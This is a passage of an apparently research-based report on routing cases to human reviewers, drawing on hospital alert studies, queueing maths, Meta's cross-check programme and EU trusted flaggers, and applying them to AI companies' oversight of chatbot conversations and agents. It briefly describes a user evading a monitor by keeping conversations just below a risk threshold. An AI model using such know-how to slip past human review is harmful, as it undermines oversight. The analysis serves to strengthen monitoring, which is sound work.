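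Wu and colleagues assume that the right answer becomes known immediately after each decision. A bank checking for fraud may find out within months, but the right answer in AI oversight may never become known. Planted test cases with known answers can provide some of the missing feedback, though somebody has to write enough of them in every subject.

Software that learns only from the cases people review can also get stuck with a wrong estimate of a model's reliability. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study software that decides whether to trust a language model's answer or send it to an expert. Suppose the model is right on 70% of a certain kind of question, but the first five answers that experts check are all correct, which happens about 17% of the time. The software might then overestimate the model's reliability on these questions and stop sending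 them to experts. Without further checks, it would have no evidence of the model's mistakes with which to correct the estimate.

The software deliberately assumes the lowest accuracy that is reasonably consistent with the evidence, so it sends more questions to experts at first and fewer once it has collected enough answers. It also accounts for how much each extra question would lengthen the experts' queue. However, the method assumes that experts are always right, so it can learn when to escalate a question but not which expert to send it to.

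Pessimism also helps with unfamiliar cases. If a new kind of attack combines chemistry with computer intrusion, a model trained on last year's queue will still score both the chemist and the security analyst, but it has no good basis for choosing between them. A sensible precaution is to have an experienced person route cases that resemble nothing in the records. That person's choices then become the first data on the new category.

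For a queue with a few dozen specialist cases a month, a written list of tested skills and some cross-training will probably work better than a learned model. Managers can still reason as in the example with A and B, which takes only rough estimates of where each person's advantage is largest. Learned routing makes more sense for large queues, such as fraud alerts, where someone later confirms or corrects the decisions.

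### Reviewers whose accuracy changes

A reviewer's skill may change over the course of a day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built software that counts how many cases a person has already handled. They assumed that accuracy rises during a warm-up and then falls. In one of their curves, accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and declines towards 50%. Every case sent to the person now makes them slightly less reliable later, which is a reason to save them for the cases that need them most. The researchers took the shape of the curves from psychology and tested the software with simulated people.

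In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) examined an existing set of image labels and found nine people who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. The researchers trained software on the accuracy curves of three annotators from that set to send a person fewer images when that person was likely to be doing badly. In simulations, it raised the combined accuracy of person and program by 0.9 to 3.3 points compared with software that ignored time. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, though for one of the three the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

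Most of the improvement came from knowing how the person's accuracy usually changed over a session. Withholding all feedback about their recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. A manager who knows that a reviewer becomes less accurate after three hours could therefore get much of the benefit from a timetable, without software that tracks every decision. Feedback was more useful when the person did not follow their usual pattern.

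When the software predicts that a person will do badly, it decides more cases itself. Mou and colleagues warn that this can reduce human oversight just when the software is wrong. Sending escalated cases to a fresher colleague would be safer, and they suggest extending the method to teams in this way. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Duy, Montreuil and Mever, 2026) addresses a related problem, in which the available reviewers change from shift to shift while their accuracy drifts.

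Mou and colleagues also point out that employers could use reviewers' accuracy records to monitor them, and argue that only the routing software should use the records. Reviewers who expect the records to affect their pay would have a reason to avoid hard cases, which would make the records less accurate.

### What happens to the specialist who gets the hardest cases

Good matching can give the best reviewer the lowest recorded accuracy, because that reviewer gets the hardest cases. Suppose a specialist is right on 85% of hard cases and 99% of easy ones, while a colleague is right on 65% and 95%. If the software sends the hard cases to the specialist and the easy ones to the colleague, the specialist's record will show 85% accuracy and the colleague's 95%. Alves and colleagues warn that employers who routinely evaluate their analysts could treat them unfairly as a result.

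The work may also wear the specialist down. In the example with A and B, the best assignment gives A only self-harm cases. The calculation assumes that A stays 95% accurate, but that accuracy may fall after months of reading about suicide.

If A were limited to eight self-harm cases in each batch of 20, A would take two fraud cases instead and B would take two self-harm cases. The expected number of correct decisions would fall slightly, from 18 to 17.4. But if reviewing only self-harm cases reduced A's accuracy on them below 89%, and the limit prevented this, the limit would lead to more correct decisions and also make A's job better. A company could test this by comparing A's results on planted self-harm cases in weeks with and without the limit.

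Alves and colleagues suggest periodically giving every reviewer some randomly chosen cases to make evaluations fair. If A and B received a tenth of their cases this way, they would make about one extra mistake in every 130 cases. But their manager could compare them on similar work, and the software would detect if B had become better at self-harm cases, which it could not do while A was taking all of them.

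## What happened when hospitals changed who receives an alert?

Hospital studies of who receives an alert involve real staff and patients, unlike most tests of routing software, and researchers can count the deaths and missed cancers afterwards. But only some of these studies assigned patients at random.

### Nurses who screen the alerts

Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system that owns 21 hospitals, has software that calculates every hour how likely each ward patient is to deteriorate. In a pilot at two hospitals, clinicians saw the scores on a dashboard. When Kaiser extended the programme to the other 19, it hid the scores from ward staff to prevent alert fatigue and sent the alerts to specially trained nurses who worked remotely. Escobar (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, describes the steps:

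1. The software raises an alert when a patient's risk of deteriorating within 12 hours reaches 8%. Deteriorating means dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care.
2. A remote nurse reviews the patient's record and contacts the hospital's rapid-response nurse. Rapid-response nurses are on duty at all hours and have no regular patients of their own.
3. The rapid-response nurse assesses the patient and contacts the patient's doctor, who can start emergency treatment, ask for an urgent palliative care consultation, or both.
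4. The remote nurse keeps following the patient and checks that staff keep to the programme's standards.

The 19 hospitals joined in stages between August 2016 and January 2019, so the researchers could compare patients who triggered an alert with similar patients whose scores would have triggered one but whose hospitals had not yet joined. The comparison group also included patients from the year before the first hospital joined.

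In the programme, 15.8% of patients died within 30 days of reaching the threshold, compared with 20.4% of patients outside it. After adjustment for age, severity of illness, trends over time and other factors, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme. The researchers estimate that it prevented about 520 deaths a year, with a plausible range of 209 to 831. Patients who never triggered an alert were no more likely to die with the programme than without it, so it doesn't seem to have drawn care away from them.

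All 19 hospitals had a lower death rate among these patients after joining than before. The programme could explain this, but so could a general improvement in care over the same years. The researchers adjusted for such trends but couldn't rule out a broad change in the hospitals' culture. Only the first three hospitals joined in a random order, and practical considerations determined when the other 16 joined.

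Even if the programme caused the whole improvement, the study doesn't show how much the remote nurses contributed, because each hospital got the algorithm, the remote nurses, the response procedure and the staff training together. To isolate the nurses' effect, some hospitals would have had to send the same alerts straight to ward staff. The two pilot hospitals had shown scores to clinicians directly, but the researchers left them out of the main analysis because their procedures differed. The records also didn't show what staff had done differently, as treatments and vital-sign checks were much the same with and without the programme.

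Programmes without remote nurses have had weaker results. Escobar cites a randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues in which automated alerts shortened hospital stays but did not change deaths in hospital or admissions to intensive care. In a study by Bedoya and colleagues, automated alerts changed neither outcome, and ward nurses largely ignored the score. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) is an exception. It compared two ward areas of a British hospital before and after the hospital began relaying abnormal vital signs to a response team. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263. Of the six studies in *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* that reported deaths in hospital, only one found a statistically significant fall.

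This pattern fits the idea that a trained intermediary helps, but the studies also differ in their algorithms, size and method of counting deaths. Kollef and colleagues' trial was much smaller than Kaiser's study, so it could have missed a benefit as large as the one at Kaiser.

The remote nurses are affordable because so many hospitals share them. In the study, about 44,000 hospital stays had an alert over three and a half years, or roughly 34 new patients a day across 19 hospitals. A single hospital would have had fewer than two a day on average, far too few to justify a dedicated nurse at all hours. AI companies with a handful of chemistry cases a week have the same problem, and sharing specialists could be one way to solve it.

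### When two people get the same alert

*Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2009) linked alerting a second clinician to worse follow-up at a veterans' hospital in Houston and its five satellite clinics. Over about eight months, radiologists there marked 1,196 outpatient scans as abnormal enough to need action, and software alerted the clinician who had ordered each scan. If that clinician was a trainee, a specialist or a stand-in, the patient's regular primary care doctor also got the alert.

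After two weeks, nobody had opened 217 of the alerts (18.1%). After four weeks, 92 patients (7.7%) had received no follow-up, such as a further test or a phone call. Eleven of them had a newly diagnosed cancer. Opening the alert made little difference, since 7.3% of opened alerts and 9.7% of unopened ones lacked timely follow-up. Clinicians could also read the radiologist's report without clicking on the alert.

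| | One recipient | Two recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 589 | 607 |
| Nobody opened the alert | 12.0% | 24.0% |
| No timely follow-up | 6.6% | 8.7% |

The raw difference in follow-up was not statistically significant. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of an unopened alert and of missing follow-up were both about twice as high when two people received the alert.

Singh and colleagues suspect that each doctor assumed the other was dealing with the result. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel less responsible for a task when someone else could also do it. It can leave work undone even when everyone involved is conscientious. Suppose that acting on an alert costs a busy doctor 3 units of effort, and that the doctor regards a neglected patient as a loss of 10. A sole recipient will always act. With two recipients, each has a reason to act only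 if the chance that the other won't is above 3 in 10. If they are alike and can't see what the other has done, they settle into each ignoring 30% of alerts, so both ignore 9%. For n recipients:

chance that nobody acts = (cost of acting / loss if nobody acts)ⁿᐟ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾

This gives 16% for three recipients and 26% for ten, so adding people makes neglect more likely.

There is some direct evidence that this happened in Houston. When the researchers phoned clinicians about results with no recorded follow-up, seven volunteered that someone else was responsible. The researchers hadn't planned to ask about this, so the true number may be higher.

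Trainees are another possible explanation. They worked in the clinic for only half a day to a day every two weeks, and alerts disappeared from the screen after two weeks. Nobody opened 94 of the 192 alerts on scans that trainees had ordered. If all of those alerts went to two people, as the hospital's rule implies, then 52 of the other 415 double alerts went unopened. That is 12.5%, almost the same as for single alerts, so trainees could account for the whole difference in the table's second row. The odds were still doubled after adjusting for trainees, but that result depends on how well the statistical model separates their effect from other differences between the two groups. Patients with double alerts may also have had more doctors and more complicated care.

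Adding a second recipient still gave much less protection than it would have if the two people had ignored alerts independently. In that case, if each ignored 12% of alerts, both would ignore only 1.4% of them.

Phone calls looked far more effective, but radiologists had to call only about emergencies, which doctors would have treated quickly anyway. When the radiologist also spoke to a clinician, and the patient wasn't admitted to hospital, 3 of 206 results lacked timely follow-up, compared with 84 of 745 with an electronic alert alone. A call reaches a particular person, who can't easily assume that someone else has taken the message.

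Later research does not settle whether an alert should go to one person or two. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a review, describes a randomised trial in which researchers looked for patients whose follow-up was late and contacted their clinicians by email, then by telephone, and finally through the clinical director. Patients got more timely follow-up, although some clinicians never responded. This supports chasing a responsible person and having a backup, but the trial did not compare one recipient with two. *Delayed or failure to follow-up abnormal breast cancer screening mammograms* cites a randomised trial in which women had better follow-up when a navigator guided them through their care. Navigators mainly help with obstacles that patients face, so this is only indirect evidence for giving an alert a single owner.

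Stanford Hospital sends its deterioration alerts to a nurse and a doctor together. According to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, the alert prompts them to meet and work through a checklist. Neither can complete that task alone, which should make it harder for each to leave the patient to the other. Because both always get the alert, we can't tell from this arrangement whether alerting only one of them would have worked as well.

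### Does a prompt response to a sepsis alert save lives?

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and early antibiotics improve the chance of survival. Johns Hopkins developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) to detect it. TREWS marks the patient's record with an icon, and clinicians can open the alert to record whether the patient has sepsis. At five hospitals, clinicians evaluated 89% of 31,591 alerts, 73% of them within three hours, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used alternative.

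The main outcome study (Adams and colleagues, 2022) covered 6,877 patients with sepsis. According to the summary in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, the adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 18.7%, when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The median time from the alert to the first antibiotic order was also nearly two hours shorter than when clinicians dismissed the alert or left it unconfirmed for more than three hours.

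Henry and colleagues found that, for patients with sepsis, clinicians in emergency departments were 22% more likely than those elsewhere to evaluate an alert within three hours. Clinicians who had recently used the system were also 22% more likely to do so than those who hadn't. Both groups also wrongly dismissed fewer alerts. Practice with the system might help, or clinicians who already trusted it might have used it more. Emergency staff also see more sepsis alerts and spend more time in the electronic record.

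No one assigned patients at random to a fast or slow response, so the two groups could have differed from the start. Clinicians more often dismissed alerts for patients who lacked typical symptoms of sepsis or were more severely ill overall. In an invented example, 10 of 100 patients with obvious sepsis die, as do 20 of 100 with confusing symptoms. Clinicians promptly confirm 80 of the obvious cases and 50 of the confusing ones, and confirmation has no effect on anyone. About 14% of the promptly confirmed patients would still die, compared with about 17% of the others, because more of the confirmed patients had obvious sepsis.

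| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptly confirmed | 130 | 18 | 13.8% |
| Not promptly confirmed | 70 | 12 | 17.1% |

In this example, patients whose alerts were confirmed have a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower, the same difference as in the real study, even though the response had no effect. The real figure is more convincing because Adams and colleagues adjusted for many differences between patients, so only differences missing from their data could still bias it. That bias could also make the response look less effective than it was, if clinicians hurried to confirm alerts for patients who already looked close to death.

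Overwork may also cause both slow responses and worse care. Roy Adams told Freethink, for *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*, that such conditions had little effect on whether clinicians responded. But they seem to have had some effect, since clinicians responded less promptly after a day with many alerts and were more likely to dismiss a true case in the evening or at night.

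In a randomised Thai trial described in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, 68% of patients with sepsis got antibiotics within an hour of arrival when staff had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% under usual care. The trial compared having an alert with not having one, so it doesn't show which clinician should receive it.

### One radiologist or two?

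European breast screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI system could select the scans that need a second reader. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

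*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) presented the final results in January. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. The counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists, no AI |
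|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading work fell by 44% in the AI group. It could have fallen by at most 50%, because a radiologist still read every scan. If a share h of scans get two readers, the work falls by (1 − h) / 2. If we ignore any extra discussion of difficult cases, a 44% fall means about 12% of scans had a second reading.

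The trial's data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI-supported screening to 18% more, so headlines about a 12% reduction overstate the result. Gommers and colleagues had planned to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and the result narrowly met that standard. The trial was too small to show that AI-supported screening was better on this measure, as they acknowledge in a passage quoted by Diagnostic Imaging.

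The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant, but some of it may come from finding harmless cancers. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, yet only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared over the next two years. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found later, perhaps at the next screening, or might never have caused symptoms. Finding slow-growing cancers sooner can be useful, but finding harmless ones leads to unnecessary treatment. Reassuringly, sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began, which are more likely to be harmless.

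MASAI's routing rule only took a second radiologist away from lower-scoring scans, although the trial is often described as evidence for concentrating experts on the riskiest cases. High-scoring scans had two readers in both groups, so extra readers can't explain the extra cancers found. Most likely, the software's marks and scores helped radiologists notice them, though having fewer scans to read may have helped too. The trial tested the routing and the marks together, so it can't separate their effects. It does provide randomised evidence that the combination cut the reading work by nearly half without making screening noticeably worse.

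A newer study, *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026), gives extra attention to high-risk patients instead of removing it from low-risk ones. It covers women whose mammograms were clear but whom an AI system had rated as high-risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an additional MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who didn't. The scarce resource was a more sensitive scan, so the result is stronger evidence for the value of a good risk score than for the value of a second reviewer.

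The MASAI trial used one AI system in one country, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Less skilled readers might do worse when they read alone, particularly on cancers the AI gave a low score.

### What an AI company could copy

Double reading and duplicate alerts both involve two people, but only double reading requires each person to record a verdict. A radiologist therefore can't skip a mammogram on the assumption that a colleague will read it. An AI company that wants two reviewers for a possible chemical attack should likewise require a separate verdict from each. If it needs only one reviewer, it could give the case to a named person with a deadline, and pass it to a named backup if that person misses the deadline. The randomised trial of staged follow-up with clinicians offers some support for using a backup. The argument for making one named person responsible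 instead of two rests on the Houston study and on reasoning about incentives.

Paging a backup only after the first reviewer fails to respond adds delay. Suppose each reviewer responds to 80% of pages within 15 minutes. The company then gets a response to 96% of cases within half an hour. If it paged both at once and each became less diligent, responding to 70% of pages within 15 minutes, 91% of cases would get a response in that time. For an AI agent that could do damage in those 15 minutes, paging both at once might be better, or the software could pause the agent while the first reviewer decides.

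Kaiser's remote nurses resemble first-line reviewers who prepare a case before they call a specialist. The evidence for using them is observational, and they had two advantages that a company would have to reproduce. Their alerts came up to 12 hours before the expected deterioration, so there was time to read the record. The person they called was also always on duty and had no other patients. A company would lack both advantages if its first-line reviewers had to send their summaries to a chemist who was asleep.

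Risk-based second review has the best evidence, but a company could easily misapply it. In the MASAI trial, a person still read every low-scoring scan. Chatbot conversations that score below a monitor's threshold usually get no human review, so the trial doesn't support raising that threshold. A closer equivalent is a company that already has two people review each escalated case and uses software to choose which cases need only one. With 200 cases a day and second reviews for only the riskiest 12%, daily reviews would fall from 400 to 224.

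Under such a rule, a user who learned to keep a conversation just below the top risk category would get one reviewer instead of two. The company could guard against this by sending a random sample of lower-scoring cases to a second reviewer and measuring how often the second reviewer finds something the first missed.

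## What happens when some cases jump the queue?

Software that scores cases by risk can determine the order in which reviewers open them and how many reviewers each case gets. When a case moves up the queue, the cases it passes wait longer. A case can move up because the reviewer picks it, because the organisation gives it priority, or because someone outside the organisation has learned how to make it look urgent.

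### What priority costs the other cases

Suppose one reviewer can finish 6 cases an hour and receives 5. If she takes them in order of arrival, they wait 50 minutes on average. Now suppose some cases have priority. She finishes her current case, then takes the oldest priority case, and opens an ordinary one only when no priority case is waiting.

| Priority cases per hour | Mean wait, priority cases | Mean wait, other cases | Mean wait, all cases |
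|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 1 | 10 minutes | 60 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 2 | 12.5 minutes | 75 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 3 | 17 minutes | 100 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 4 | 25 minutes | 150 minutes | 50 minutes |
| All 5 | 50 minutes | – | 50 minutes |

The figures come from two formulas, where r is the average time until the reviewer finishes her current case (counting zero when she is idle), p is the share of her time that priority cases take up, and u is her utilisation:

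priority wait = r / (1 − p)

other wait = r / ((1 − p)(1 − u))

The reviewer is busy five-sixths of the time, and when she is busy, her current case has ten minutes left on average, so r is 5/6 × 10, or about 8.3 minutes. With one priority case an hour, p is 1/6, and the formulas give average waits of 10 minutes for priority cases and 60 minutes for the others.

Priority doesn't reduce the average wait, which stays at 50 minutes in every row. Giving priority to one dangerous case an hour is worthwhile, because that case waits 40 minutes less and the other four each wait ten minutes more. If four of the five cases have priority, each waits only 25 minutes less and the fifth waits 100 minutes more.

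Like Erlang C, the formulas assume independent arrivals and exponential handling times, here with the same average for both kinds of case. They also assume that nobody withdraws a case and that the order doesn't depend on how long each case will take. If the reviewer took short cases first, the average wait would fall. With a 5-minute and a 20-minute case waiting, the average wait is 2.5 minutes if she starts with the short one and 10 minutes if she starts with the long one.

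Priority can also hide a shortage of reviewers. If arrivals rose to 7 an hour, 4 of them with priority, the priority cases would wait about 30 minutes, only slightly longer than before, but the backlog of ordinary cases would grow by one every hour. A manager who watched only the urgent cases might not notice. *Managing Scarce MRI Capacity in Overloaded Queueing Systems*, which models waiting lists for scans, similarly found that policies focused on the patients for whom delay was worst gave the others much less service than policies designed for the whole system did.

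### When reviewers choose their next case

Radiologists in one study departed from the assigned order of their queues more than 42% of the time, according to Zipkin, in *Flexibility Can Actually Hurt Your Productivity*. The study, *Discretionary Task Ordering* (Ibanez, Clark and colleagues, 2018), covered 2.4 million readings. The radiologists favoured scans that resembled the one they had just read and scans they expected to finish quickly. They departed from the order more often as they gained experience, and when their queues were longer or more varied.

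Radiologists took 13% longer to read scans they chose for themselves than scans they read in the order given. A simple comparison could have been misleading, because radiologists might abandon the order when they are tired and already slow. Ibanez and colleagues isolated the effect of leaving the order by relying on the random assignment of scans to queues, which meant that only some radiologists had a quick or similar scan further down the list.

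In a typical version of the analysis in the online appendix by Ibanez and colleagues, reading a scan out of order added about 9% to reading time, before any allowance for experience. The increase was nearly four percentage points larger when the radiologist jumped to the quickest scan and nearly two points smaller when the scan resembled the last one. It also shrank with experience. Radiologists did read faster when similar scans happened to arrive one after another, so repetition helps, but searching the list for similar scans seems to take more time than it saves.

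Health Imaging quotes the researchers' estimate that following the assigned order could have saved 2,494 hours a year. If the reviewer in the example took 13% longer on 42% of her cases, her average handling time would rise from 10 minutes to about 10.5, and the mean wait would rise from 50 minutes to about 76. Taking the quick cases first would offset some of that increase. The study measured speed, not accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the radiologists read their chosen scans better.

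Radiologists with their own queues eventually have to read the scans they skip, but emergency physicians choose from a shared queue, so a difficult patient whom one doctor avoids may go to a colleague. *Task Selection and Workload* examined how workload affects which patients doctors choose. An early version (KC, Staats and colleagues, 2017) used two years of records from one American hospital, with more than 90,000 visits, and counted patients with less acute conditions as easy. For each extra patient already in a doctor's care, the odds that the doctor would pick an easy patient next rose by 18%. If a doctor with four patients had a 20% chance of picking an easy one, the same doctor with seven would have about a 29% chance.

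Easy patients leave sooner, so a doctor who picks them looks productive. In the final version of their study, KC, Staats and colleagues (2020) used six years of data and found that doctors who did this seemed to get through more patients per shift, but got through fewer once the researchers adjusted for the complexity of the work. Seeing easier patients was also linked to less improvement in speed over time. In the 2017 version, the half of doctors most inclined to pick easy patients when busy took 5.6% longer per patient than the other half, after allowing for difficulty.

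That comparison doesn't prove that avoiding hard patients made the doctors slower, because doctors who were already slow might have had more reason to look for easy ones. The explanation for the preference is also uncertain. The 2017 version attributed it to the good feeling of finishing something and found no support for a sense of progress as the cause, but the 2020 version attributes it to fatigue and a sense of progress. Both explanations rest on laboratory work that one author, Francesca Gino, was responsible for. The other three authors never had the raw data from that work, according to Many Co-Authors, a project that records who collected the data in papers Gino co-wrote. Gino had no part in collecting or analysing the hospital data, so the finding about emergency doctors doesn't depend on the laboratory work.

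Pay can also influence which cases people avoid. WVU Today's *As patients wait for imaging results, WVU research links delays* (2023) describes Quiroga and colleagues' study of 2.1 million scans from 62 hospitals. The 115 radiologists worked from home, chose scans from a shared pool and often earned a fee for each one. They tended to pick scans that paid well for the work involved, even when higher-priority scans were waiting.

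They didn't seem to neglect patients in medical danger. The delays fell mostly on "expedited" scans, which matter to the hospital because, for example, a patient can't go home and free a bed until someone reads the scan. An oversight queue could have the same problem. Reviewers with a daily target might open an obvious attack plan immediately but leave a long, ambiguous conversation until the next day, even though it may be the case that most needs a person.

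### The case for letting reviewers choose

Reviewers sometimes have information that the routing software lacks. A reviewer who has just spent 20 minutes learning how a fraud works can recognise the same scheme in a case further down the queue. She may also notice that two conversations come from the same user and should be reviewed together. Under a strict order, she would have to put that knowledge aside, or the second case would go to someone who has to start from nothing.

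Choosing easy work may help people cope. KC and colleagues found that doctors who chose easier patients more often had steadier treatment times, because they avoided taking on the slowest patients when they were busiest. A radiologist writing for Diagnostic Imaging defends clearing quick scans first, saying that a shorter stack feels better, that fewer people ask about what remains, and that nobody else suffers if the same person will read every scan anyway. That defence doesn't hold for a shared queue, and it is weaker when one of the slow cases is urgent.

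The evidence supports giving reviewers limited discretion over which case to take next better than it supports full discretion or none. Reviewers could choose among the next three or four cases, so they would have little to search through, while software assigns urgent cases directly. The radiology results suggest giving more freedom to experienced reviewers, who lose less time by choosing. A manager would still have to watch for reviewers who use this freedom to avoid hard cases, especially near the end of a shift.

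### Meta's list of protected users

Meta's cross-check programme gave certain users' posts extra review before removing them. In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal revealed how the programme favoured influential people. Meta then asked its Oversight Board for advice, and the Board published its *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* in December 2022.

The protected lists covered governments and civic figures, media organisations, businesses, creators, advertisers and people caught up in major events. They also covered users whose posts Meta had often removed by mistake, and accounts involved in legal disputes. One criterion was the seniority of the Meta executives who would have to deal with the consequences of a mistake. Meta had no comprehensive system for deciding which journalists or human rights defenders to include. It refused to give the Board the list, citing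 privacy law, and after almost five months provided limited data without names.

If software or a reviewer decided that a listed user's post broke the rules, the post stayed up while it went through as many as four more reviews:

1. A regional team with knowledge of the local language and context.
2. The Early Response Team, which could apply exceptions, for example for newsworthy posts.
3. The same team together with policy experts and staff from public policy, communications and legal.
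4. Meta's global leadership.

The process ended as soon as any reviewer found that the post was allowed. This protects innocent posts, but every extra review is another chance to clear a violating one by mistake. Suppose each reviewer recognises a violation 90% of the time and the reviewers err independently. A violating post that needs two more reviews would come down 81% of the time, and one that needs four would come down only 66% of the time.

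The Early Response Team was more senior and could apply more of Meta's rules than the regional team could, but it had no language or regional expertise. It relied on the regional team's translations and explanations, and its reviewers might not have been able to read some posts they had the power to remove, such as posts in dialects like those in the Arabic cases of 2021.

These reviews took more than five days on average, but about 12 days for users in the United States and about 17 for Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. When the Brazilian footballer Neymar posted intimate images of someone without their consent, the images stayed up for more than a day, which Meta blamed on a backlog, and received 56 million views.

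Posts from unlisted users could also get a second review if an algorithm flagged them as possible mistaken removals. But the regional teams had to review listed users' posts first and got to the others only if they had capacity left. If they didn't reach a post within two to four days, Meta carried out its original decision.

Many of those decisions were probably wrong. When reviewers did reach the posts that the algorithm had selected, they found about 80% of them acceptable in early 2022 and about 70% that spring. The share may have been lower among posts that timed out, since reviewers were supposed to start with the highest-ranked ones. For listed users, the share varied between 30% and 90%. When it was low, Meta was using its scarcest reviewers mainly to delay the removal of posts that broke the rules.

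Cross-check had a reasonable purpose, because Meta was taking about 100 million enforcement actions a day and a 1% error rate would mean a million mistakes daily. But the Board found no sign that Meta tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. Without that comparison, Meta could show that the extra reviewers often disagreed with the first decision, but not that their decisions were better.

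### What Meta changed and what it refused

The Board made 32 recommendations. Meta agreed to separate users listed for business reasons from those listed for human rights reasons where it could, and to use reviewers who knew the language and region wherever possible. It promised to set time limits for decisions and clear the backlog for listed users. It said it already removed some extremely harmful posts before the extra review and would look for ways to limit the harm from others. Meta audits most of its lists yearly, but checks a small group of former officials and other civic figures only every three years.

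Meta refused to let users apply for protection or to label protected accounts publicly. It argued that applications would attract people trying to game the system, and that labels would make the accounts targets and lead to more false reports. Those risks are real for a dissident, but they are a less convincing reason to hide the protection of government bodies and large advertisers, which were among the accounts the Board wanted labelled. Meta also declined to require a second employee to approve each addition to a list, because this would take staff away from urgent cases, and offered audits and quality checks instead.

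Meta has since tried to extend the protection instead of abolishing it. In March 2025 it asked the Board how cross-check could cover more users, according to its *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. As one result, Meta invested more in Dynamic-Multi Review, a system meant to reduce mistaken removals on a large scale while Meta's most specialised reviewers continue to handle highly sensitive posts, such as those about activism and journalism. This would spread the benefit more fairly if Meta has enough reviewers. If it doesn't, priority would be worth less and less as more cases get it, as the table of waits shows.

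### Trusted flaggers in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act gives priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", unlike cross-check, which protects certain people who write posts. A national regulator can give this status to an organisation that has expertise in detecting illegal content, is independent of the platforms, and reports diligently, accurately and objectively. Platforms must prioritise the organisation's reports within its area of expertise and decide them without undue delay, but they still decide for themselves whether a post is illegal.

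This arrangement avoids some of cross-check's faults. The criteria are public, and the regulator chooses the flaggers, so a platform can't favour its advertisers. Trusted flaggers must publish a report on their work at least once a year. If a platform finds that a flagger has sent many inaccurate or poorly supported notices, it must tell the regulator, which can investigate and withdraw the flagger's status.

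The Act's preamble says that the number of trusted flaggers should stay limited so that the status keeps its value. But a few large organisations could fill a queue as easily as many small ones, so the share of reports that get priority matters more than the number of flaggers. Reports from experts may also go to reviewers who lack the same expertise. For example, a child protection charity may accurately describe a coded phrase to a moderator who has never seen it and has half a minute to decide.

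### When software ranks the cases

Radiology departments can reorder scans using facts they already know. Radiology Business' *Simple IT tweak fuels same-day radiologist reads and clinic visits* describes software at a Harvard-affiliated practice that moves a scan up the list when the patient has a clinic appointment within four hours. With the change, about 56% of reports had usable findings ready by the time of the appointment. An appointment time is rarely wrong. An AI system that ranks scans by how dangerous they look has to interpret them first, and when it misses something, the patient moves down the list. (The MASAI trial doesn't settle how much this matters, because it did not measure the effect of reading scans in a different order.)

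The single reviewer's queue gives an idea of the trade-off. Suppose an AI gives priority to one case an hour and catches 80% of the dangerous ones. Those wait ten minutes and the dangerous cases it misses wait 60:

0.80 × 10 + 0.20 × 60 = 20 minutes

Dangerous cases now wait an average of 20 minutes, compared with 50 minutes without the AI. But one in five of them waits longer than it would have without the AI. The average doesn't show this, so a manager should also look at the longest waits among cases that turned out to be dangerous.

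Making the AI more cautious may not help. If it prioritized four cases an hour to catch 95% of the dangerous ones, the dangerous cases would wait about 31 minutes on average (0.95 × 25 + 0.05 × 150). The AI would miss fewer of them, but each missed case would wait two and a half hours. If the AI chose one case an hour at random, it would catch 20% of the dangerous cases, and their average wait would be 50 minutes, the same as with no AI. Ranking therefore shortens the average wait for dangerous cases only if the AI prioritizes a larger share of them than of all cases.

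A reviewer who knows that a case was ranked low might also read it less carefully, much as an unmarked mammogram seemed to reassure the readers in Taib and colleagues' study. The software could hide the rank, though reviewers might guess it from how long the case had waited.

### How outsiders move cases up the queue

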